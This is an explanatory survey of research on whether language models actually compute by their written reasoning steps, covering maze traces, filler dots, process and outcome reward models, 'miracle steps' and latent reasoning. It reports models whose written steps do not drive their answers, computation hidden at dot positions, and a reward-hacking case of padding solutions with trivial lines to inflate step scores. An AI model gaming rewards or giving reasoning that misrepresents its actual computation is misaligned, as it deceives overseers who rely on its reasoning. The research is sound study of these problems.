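Valmeekam and colleagues trained three networks on mazes and their correct paths. They gave the first the correct search traces as well, and the second traces swapped at random, so that each described a search of some other maze. The third got no traces. They tested the networks on five types of maze, three without loops and two with loops. The table shows how often each network wrote a legal path to the goal, whether or not it was the shortest.

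| Training mazes | Written steps | Wilson, no loops | Kruskal, no loops | Long corridors, no loops | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Wilson | Correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson | Swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
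| Random walls | Swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

Training on swapped traces helped nearly as much as training on correct ones, and it usually helped more outside the training distribution. The biggest gaps are in the last two rows, and they appeared again in repeated runs. With another random seed, the scores on random walls were 64.9% for correct traces and 86.8% for swapped ones. A different random swap gave 86.4%.

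Part of this advantage may come from reaching an answer more often rather than from being better at finding paths. Across all five types of maze, 36% of outputs from the Wilson network trained on correct traces had a formatting error in the trace, compared with 10% for the one trained on swapped traces. For the networks trained on random walls, the figures were 31% and 4%. Networks trained on correct traces also often kept writing until they reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, without giving a valid path. A network that has learned to write any plausible trace doesn't have to sustain a real search, which may make it easier to reach an answer.

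The networks trained on correct traces didn't always use the traces they wrote. In about one in six cases where the trace followed the rules of A*, the network then gave a different path from the one the trace implied. On familiar Wilson mazes, though, 97.7% of correct paths came after a fully valid trace. This measure is strict, since one wrong line makes the whole trace invalid, and the result is consistent with the network relying on its trace for those mazes.

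The link was weaker on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another network on 50,000 mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a path for only 16.2% of them, and about half of those paths followed a valid trace. The network had correct supervision for every step of the algorithm but didn't learn to run it for much longer than in training.

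Training on a mix of correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on either kind alone. With 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped and 60.0% when three quarters were, but accuracy recovered when all of them were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness, and *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group, suggests this again. A simpler reading is that a network can learn to ignore the traces if all of them are swapped, but can't distinguish the correct traces from the swapped ones when trained on a mixture.

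Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the random-wall network's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The results were different for Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model that Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes:

| Written steps | Wilson | Kruskal | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
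|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Correct traces beat swapped ones on every type of maze, by 23 points on long corridors. The paper presents these figures as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the model before fine-tuning. But so did the model trained on paths alone, which did slightly or much better than the swapped-trace model on four of the five types. Only the networks trained from scratch therefore support the claim that correctness doesn't matter.

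### Dots in place of steps

A trace from the wrong maze could help because it lets the network do more computation. Every extra token adds a position with its own hidden states, whatever the token means. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) had shown this effect with rows of dots in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*.

In the main task, 3SUM, the network gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, ignoring carries. For instance, 10, 73 and 27 do, because both columns add up to 10. A four-layer network with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy when dots separated the question from the answer. Without the dots, it did much worse on longer lists, even with five times as many training steps. In a second task, the network had to count the pairs that add up to zero after a hidden shift of the digits, and it scored 94% with dots.

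For 3SUM, the network can use each dot to add one pair of strings and check whether a third string completes the sum, and it can do this for all the dots in parallel. Dots don't let it carry out a longer calculation in which each step needs the one before it. A dot is the same token whatever the network has computed, so unlike a written step, it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer.

The network also didn't learn to use the dots from answers alone; it needed intermediate supervision. Pfau and colleagues trained it on a mix of examples with dots and examples with the sums of all the pairs written out, a calculation the network could spread across the dots. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't teach it to use the dots.

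Earlier commercial models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from meaningless tokens on ordinary benchmarks, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that frontier-scale models carry out multi-step calculations at the positions of dots or counting sequences. The hidden states at those positions affect the answer, and intermediate values can be decoded from them even though the visible text contains none.

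### Reading an answer from a shuffled chain

*Beyond Semantics* changed the steps during training. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* changed finished chains of thought without retraining the models, then made them answer immediately. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters, on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Change to the finished chain | Accuracy |
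|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Lines shuffled | 90.9% |
| All words shuffled | 62.2% |
| Letters masked | 96.0% |
| Answer masked wherever it appears | 73.3% |
| Answer and all digits masked | 0% |
| Every word replaced by a random word from the chain | 3.3% |

According to the abstract, shuffling the lines lowers scores by less than half a percentage point. That is true for AIME but not for programming problems, where the order of lines matters more than it does in a list of results. On those problems, GPT-OSS fell from 50.3% to 43.4% and the smaller OLMo from 55.9% to 46.3%.

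Masking the answer is more informative than shuffling because the model can't simply find the answer in the chain. The model still got 73.3% of problems right, presumably by working out the last part from the remaining numbers. So the order of the lines hardly affected these answers, although shuffling all the words lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points. The content mattered far more, since the model could not have answered with the wrong numbers or none, whereas the maze networks could still answer with swapped traces.

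### Does the model compute by its written steps?

Training with written steps often raises accuracy, but neither higher accuracy nor a chain that reads well shows that the model computes its answer from those steps. Irrelevant steps can also raise accuracy, as the maze networks and the dots demonstrate.

Swapped traces might help by adding computation, as dots do. This could explain the maze results, but it would still mean that the calculation takes place in the hidden states and that the written search has no part in it. It would also limit how far the results extend, because extra positions help only with work that the network can do in parallel. Training a network with a row of dots as long as the usual trace would test this explanation, but Valmeekam and colleagues don't report such a control.

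Swapped traces may also act as extra training data or as a regulariser, which keeps the network from fitting the training set too closely. Each trace is a correct search of some maze, so by predicting it a network can still learn which cells are neighbours and how distances change from one to the next. It could then use these facts to find the path. Training on traces with the same length and vocabulary but no valid moves would separate this benefit from the effect of extra positions.

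Another possibility, suggested by the star graph, is that the network may learn to read the path from the trace instead of finding it in the maze, since a correct trace contains the information needed to write the path. When the trace is wrong on an unfamiliar maze, the path is then wrong too. Swapped traces prevent this, so the network has to learn from the maze itself. But the network trained on paths alone also had to do that and reached only 10%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

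The maze results may also not apply to arithmetic. A search explores many cells that aren't on the final path, and mistakes about those cells don't necessarily change the path. But in column addition, every carry affects the answer. If a network adding 47 and 38 writes a carry of 0 instead of 1 and uses it, it gets 75 instead of 85.

That reply works only if the network uses the carry. Lee and colleagues' addition networks reached full accuracy even when the digits and carries in their training scratchpads were random, although they needed more examples. Short sums are easy enough to solve without a scratchpad, so the networks could learn to ignore it. In one of Dziri and colleagues' multiplication tests, most of GPT-3's correct answers followed at least one wrong step.

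The content of the steps should matter much more when a network can't learn the task from answers alone. In hidden parity, for example, products taken from another random string are uncorrelated with the current bits, so swapped steps would still give the network extra positions but no information about which bits to multiply.

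## Mathematical word problems: rewarding steps or rewarding answers

A program can check every carry in a sum and every line of a maze search, but it can't easily check the steps of a word problem solution written in ordinary English. Unlike in the earlier tasks, developers usually start with a pretrained model that can already write plausible solutions, so they can let it write its own steps instead of giving it steps to copy, and reward either those steps or the final answer.

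### Right answers from wrong steps

Suppose Mia buys 4 packs of 6 pencils and gives away 5. A model works out how many are left:

4 × 6 = 26

26 − 5 = 19

Both lines are wrong. The first result is 2 too high and the subtraction takes away 2 too many, so the errors cancel and the final answer, 19, is correct. Outcome supervision would therefore reward the whole solution.

In real cases, it is often less clear whether a step is correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the problem asks how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculates 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but gives the second line with the explanation that "there are 2 days in a day". A human judge would mark this step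 as wrong, even though the calculation is valid. A count of wrong steps therefore includes bad explanations as well as bad calculations.

### How a reward model scores steps

A reward model is usually a language model trained to score solutions instead of writing them. Uesato and colleagues trained two kinds, which both estimate after each step how likely it is that the label is "correct". They differ in what the label means:

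- In an outcome-supervised reward model, every step gets the label of the final answer. Both lines of the pencil solution count as correct.
- In a process-supervised reward model, a step counts as correct only if it and all the steps before it are right. Both lines of the pencil solution count as incorrect.

Human annotators supplied the process labels by marking the first major mistake in each solution. Every step before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. Because the dataset was small, the process-supervised model started from the outcome-supervised model's weights, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

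A reward model can help to choose among solutions. The writing model produced 96 solutions to each problem, and the chosen answer was the one with the highest total score:

f* = the answer f that maximises Σ s_i over all solutions i that end in f,

where s_i is the score of solution i. If three solutions ending in 21 score 0.2 each and one ending in 19 scores 0.9, this method chooses 19, while a majority vote would choose 21.

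The scores can also be used to train the model that writes the solutions. In the step-level version, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one with the highest score. It then trained on the finished solutions, and the procedure ran for up to five rounds. With an outcome-supervised reward model, it wrote 96 complete solutions and trained on the one with the highest score. The simplest version used no reward model and trained on solutions that ended in the right answer.

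### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues tested these methods on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. The last column of the table shows how many solutions with a correct answer contained at least one wrong step.

| Training of the writing model | How it chose the answer | Wrong answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
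| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Own solutions picked by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then step-level rewards | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

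The main result, in the first two rows, is that training on answers led to nearly as many correct answers as training on human-written solutions, with at most four tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. But when the model trained on answers got an answer right, its steps were more often wrong. If a step counts as wrong only when both raters say so, this happened in 7.9% of its correct answers, compared with 4.8% for the model trained on human-written solutions. If one rater is enough, the figures are 31.7% and 18.0%. The size of the difference is uncertain because people checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed.

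Reward models made the type of label less important. When the model trained on solutions chosen by an outcome reward model, instead of by whether their answers were right, wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the answer labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the reward model than working out the answer internally.

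Better steps on GSM8K didn't lead to better answers on unfamiliar problems. On pre-algebra questions from MATH, a harder collection, every model got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no clear pattern by type of supervision.

A larger comparison at OpenAI in 2023 favoured step labels more clearly. It used PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues had. With process supervision, the system solved 78% of a representative sample of MATH test problems, significantly more than with outcome supervision. Selecting which solutions people should label, instead of choosing them at random, made the labels considerably more useful. Process supervision also did better than outcome supervision on recent science and mathematics exams from outside the training data.

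### Rewarding only the answer

Human step labels are expensive, while a program can check a final answer against the correct one with little computation. According to the survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), outcome rewards became a mainstream way to train models for mathematics and code, with DeepSeek-R1 as the standard example. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

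In the widely used GRPO algorithm, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution's reward is compared with the group average. If two of eight solutions reach the right answer, the average reward is 0.25, so those two score 0.75 above it and the other six score 0.25 below. Every token in a solution receives the same credit. If the pencil solution is one of the two that reach the right answer, its incorrect step "4 × 6 = 26" gets as much credit as a correct step in the other.

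Over many solutions, this crude signal can still favour correct steps, because they usually lead to correct answers more often. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, express the condition as a ratio:

ρ = P(right answer | the model takes this step) / P(right answer | it takes another step).

Training makes the step more common if ρ is above 1 and rarer if it is below 1. Suppose the model in the pencil example tends to subtract 7 instead of 5. Solutions that start with 26 might then reach the right answer 60% of the time, while those that start with the correct 24 reach it only 30% of the time. For the correct step, ρ is 0.5, so training on answers teaches the model to write 26.

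If each correct step gives a clear advantage, training finds the whole correct chain in a number of updates that grows with the square of the chain's length. But if a partly correct chain is no better than a wrong one, training can take exponentially long, much as in hidden parity. Barzilai and colleagues also prove that a poor starting model can settle on wrong steps even for very simple procedures. The model they analyze already has a fixed set of skills, and training changes only how often it uses each one at each step, so the theory doesn't cover learning new skills.

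### What outcome rewards do to the steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined correct answers with unsound solutions from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on outcome rewards. They sorted the faults into six types:

| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked operation | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
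| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Rule based on a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for all n | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | A confused derivation suddenly followed by the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Taking a triangle to be equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

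Some of these faults are gaps in rigour that a teacher might forgive. Miracle steps are more worrying because the answer doesn't seem to come from the written calculation. To test whether the model could reach the answer without that calculation, Mang and colleagues made it answer directly and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other faults.

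Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some answers during pretraining. The evidence is consistent with this, but 64 guesses give the model many chances to reach the right answer by estimating, and the comparison uses few cases. Repeating the test on problems written after the model's training data was collected would show whether it had memorised the answers or estimated them well.

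Two stronger models, GPT-5 and o4-mini, both among the leading models in 2025, made such errors too. On 32 problems chosen because the small model had only ever solved them by unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers came from unsound reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the problems were picked to provoke such errors, we can infer little from these figures about how often unsound solutions occur on ordinary problems.

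Mang and colleagues trained a reward model to score each complete solution against a list of criteria for that problem. On the 2024 AIME competition, training with these rewards led to at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for outcome rewards alone. Miracle steps, which jump to the right answer without a valid derivation, became 71% less common. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the reward is for the solution as a whole and the criteria add information about each problem that outcome training lacks.

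A solution can also be sound without the model using it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. Their measure of causal importance is

CIR = (1/T) · Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T),

where p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k of its T reasoning tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probabilities differ. If the answer is as likely before the reasoning as after it, CIR is zero. A second measure, sufficiency, asks whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning and the question together. Any explicit statement of the answer is first removed from the text.

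Yu and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with outcome rewards on each of 40 reasoning tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On a matrix-rearrangement task, accuracy improved while the model's written steps shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. The written steps were apparently unnecessary there, as they were for the addition networks that could ignore a random scratchpad.

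Both measures rose reliably only when training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. That makes sense if a model learns to rely on its steps when it can't solve the task otherwise. But causal importance will be low for a model that finishes the calculation early and then spends most of its text checking it, even though the model used its steps.

Training on a small set of good written solutions before reinforcement learning reversed the decline and raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward did the same without changing accuracy. Neither measure tests whether the steps are correct, so a model that actually used the wrong 26 to reach 19 would score well on causal importance.

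### Training a judge on answers alone

Developers who want step rewards without paying for human labels often use Monte Carlo estimates. They have a model continue the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. This measures whether the model can still succeed from that step, so a wrong step such as "4 × 6 = 26" gets a good label if the model often recovers from it.

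Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to judge each step of a solution without direct supervision of its step labels. The model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels every step, then predicts whether the answer is right. The reward depends only on that last prediction. Training took 3,200 solutions labelled as right or wrong.

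They tested it on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The scores are F1 values, which combine success on faulty and sound solutions:

| Judge | Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Monte Carlo | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Human (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
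| Qwen3 Thinking, 4B | None for judging | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| The same model after training | Answers only | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| o1-mini | None for judging | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The older judges did much worse on the competition problems in the last two columns than on GSM8K. This is consistent with a finding cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) that step-level reward models typically fail to generalise beyond GSM8K and MATH. The performance of the judge trained on answers dropped much less.

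The judges in the table also differ in their underlying models. A fairer comparison used the same four-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct model throughout. It averaged 63.8 without training, 61.7 after training on Monte Carlo labels, and 77.7 after training with Fan and colleagues' method. The improvement depended on the model writing out its reasoning before labeling the steps. Without that reasoning, training improved its step-checking by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with it.

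Fan and colleagues explain the effect with a bound:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

Here Z is the judge's written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome and R the network's representation before it starts to reason. I measures shared information, H measures uncertainty, and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty left by an error rate of P_e. Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common, R contains no information about which is which, and the step labels fully determine the outcome. With an error rate of 10%, the reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

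The bound doesn't explain why the judge can locate errors, though, because the statement "there is a mistake somewhere" already provides that much information. And if the network can guess the outcome from some other feature of the solution, the first term shrinks and the judge no longer has to check the steps.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step-checking peaked early and then declined. A version first trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both and stayed stable. Fan and colleagues conclude that the method needs a starting model that already tends to check solutions step by step. They suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the model's responses get shorter.

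The gains were smaller, averaging between 2.5 and 5.4 points, on tasks where a model uses tools over several turns. An agent can fail these tasks by omitting a necessary action, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

A better step-checker also helps only a little in choosing answers. When the trained Thinking model picked the best of eight solutions, accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks was 73.3%, compared with 72.8% for the same model before training and 67.8% for a majority vote. These results all concern models that judge solutions. Checking the steps helps a judge predict the outcome, but a model that writes solutions is rewarded for the answer and may not need sound steps.

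### Scores that a model can exploit

A learned reward model overrates some steps, and a model trained against it can learn to produce them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that this can raise the reward without improving the reasoning, which makes step scores risky as the main training signal. For example, if the total reward is the sum of the step scores, a model can increase it by adding obvious lines such as "6 = 6". Using the lowest step score instead removes that incentive but doesn't correct errors in the scores.

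Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, obtained step scores from a different source. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router gives each expert a probability and sends the token to the likeliest few. Deng and colleagues noticed that the selected experts tend to receive more of the total probability in steps that other reward models rate highly. They combined three quantities for each step i:

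C_i = M_i + H_i − D_i.

M is the average probability given to the selected experts, H is the same average over the beginning of the step, and D is how much this probability varies within the step. Deng and colleagues rescaled each quantity to run from 0 to 1 within the solution before adding them. They then trained a separate reward model to predict C_i from the text, so that it also works for models without experts.

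They used these scores to decide where a model should try again. The model keeps everything before its lowest-scoring step and rewrites the rest. For each of five models, this beat the best competing reward model by an average of 1.4 to 1.7 points across six benchmarks, and it was best or tied for best in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The benchmarks included coding and logic as well as mathematics, and Deng and colleagues report that the reward model also transfers across tasks.

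The results don't show that such scores would work as rewards in reinforcement learning. Because of the rescaling, a score only shows how a step compares with others in the same solution, so even the highest-scoring step may be wrong and the lowest-scoring one correct. The original link between routing and quality is also based on judgements by other reward models, so it may share their errors.

### Does learning require step labels?

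Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome labels contain almost as much usable information as step labels, under certain conditions. Their method fits a reward r to individual steps so that the totals match the observed outcomes:

minimise Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²,

where s_h is the text before step h, a_h the step itself, H the number of steps and R the reward for the whole solution. If solutions with steps A and B score 2 in total, those with A and C score 1, and those with B and C score 1, then A and B must be worth 1 each and C nothing.

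With N solutions, the error in predicting how well a new model will do is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡| / δ) / N),

where |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage: it is large if the new model often takes steps that were rare in the data. With everything else equal, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed to guarantee the same error by eight. That is a high price, but far from exponential.

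*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) derives an advantage for step labels that grows in proportion to n/log n, where n is the number of steps. Jia and colleagues' theorem allows for differences of this size, so the two results are compatible.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether gradient descent can find the solution. In hidden parity, about n examples are enough to identify the right bits, yet gradient descent fails without intermediate results. The theorem doesn't guarantee sound steps either, because it concerns the total reward. If that reward is 1 for a right answer, the fitted step rewards can give "4 × 6 = 26" a positive value whenever that step tends to lead to a right answer.

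Jia and colleagues also show which quantity to use when a developer derives step rewards from outcomes. The chance of success after a step can be a misleading reward, because on an easy problem even a useless step is followed by a right answer most of the time. The advantage function instead measures the change that a step brings:

advantage = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

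Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any model can serve as an optimal step reward. With Monte Carlo labels, a step's advantage is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it. A step that raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 80% scores +0.2, a useless step scores 0, and an error that lowers the chance from 60% to 30% scores −0.3. The wrong product in the pencil example could still have a positive advantage, because "optimal" here refers to reaching right answers.

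### Steps that stay in hidden states

Step rewards depend only on what a model writes, and Uesato and colleagues caution that the written reasoning need not match the calculation inside the network. Some models replace written steps with hidden ones. Instead of producing a word, the network feeds vectors from its hidden states back in as the next input. Each vector can depend on the one before, which gives the network extra sequential computation. With answers as the only training signal, it could in principle learn to use these vectors for intermediate results.

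Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with GPT-2 on an enlarged version of GSM8K:

| Training | Hidden steps | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | No | 18.7% |
| Answers only, two versions | Yes | 9.8% and 18.3% |
| Answers only, hidden steps added gradually | Yes | 18.7% |
| Hidden steps gradually replace written ones | Yes | 31.2% |
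| The same, each hidden step also matched to an average word vector | Yes | 23.2% |
| The same, a decoder instead reconstructs each written step | Yes | 34.9%, or 39.1% with two vectors per step |
| Written steps, also at test time | No | 43.1% |

The hidden steps brought no improvement when the model was trained on answers alone. Chen and colleagues found that most of the training signal reached the first hidden step and little reached the later ones. Adding the hidden steps gradually didn't help either, so the improvement to 31.2% came from training on the remaining written steps, not from the gradual schedule alone.

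That training resembles stepwise internalisation, which also improved accuracy on GSM8K, except that hidden vectors replace the removed text. After the first k steps have become hidden, the network still has to predict step k + 1 and everything after, so the hidden vectors must contain the information needed to predict them. As in stepwise internalisation, resetting the optimiser at each stage mattered, and accuracy reached only 24.7% without it.

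The form of the extra supervision made a large difference. Training each hidden step to match the average of its word vectors lowered accuracy by 8 points. An average ignores word order, so "12 − 5" and "5 − 12" have the same target. Even when Chen and colleagues gave the network the averages of the correct steps, it got only 41.2% of answers right, although the steps themselves would have almost revealed the answer. Reconstructing the text instead requires the vectors to preserve word order, but doesn't specify how they represent it.

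The best hidden steps were still 4 points behind written ones, and the experiments used only one small model. They also relied on written solutions for every training problem, a requirement that outcome rewards were meant to avoid. The decoder makes hidden steps partly readable, so a reward model could in principle score the decoded steps, but these aren't necessarily the steps the network used.
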